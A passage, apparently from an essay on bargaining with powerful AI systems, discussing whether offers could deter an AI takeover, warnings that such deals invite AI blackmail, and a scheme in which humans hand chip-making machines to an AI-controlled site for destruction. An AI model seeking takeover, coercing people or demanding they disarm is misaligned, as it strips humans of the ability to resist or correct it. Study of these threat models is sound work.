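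More trust wouldn't necessarily make the AI safer to deal with. Stastny and colleagues doubt that offers would work on powerful AIs with unlimited ambitions, which might ignore the offers and try to take over. Stephen Fowler, commenting on Nardo's proposal, feared that this kind of research would make credible blackmail more likely. Under such a deal, an AI that could confirm humans had disarmed would also know they could no longer resist its next demand.

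The AI would need to trust humans least if it destroyed the equipment itself. Humans could deliver their lithography machines and chips to a site that the AI controlled, where it could count and crush them. The AI might decide to keep them instead, so humans would be wise to smash the machines' mirrors and drill through the chips before sending them. Humans couldn't use this method for equipment they wanted to keep in storage, because they would lose it by handing it over.
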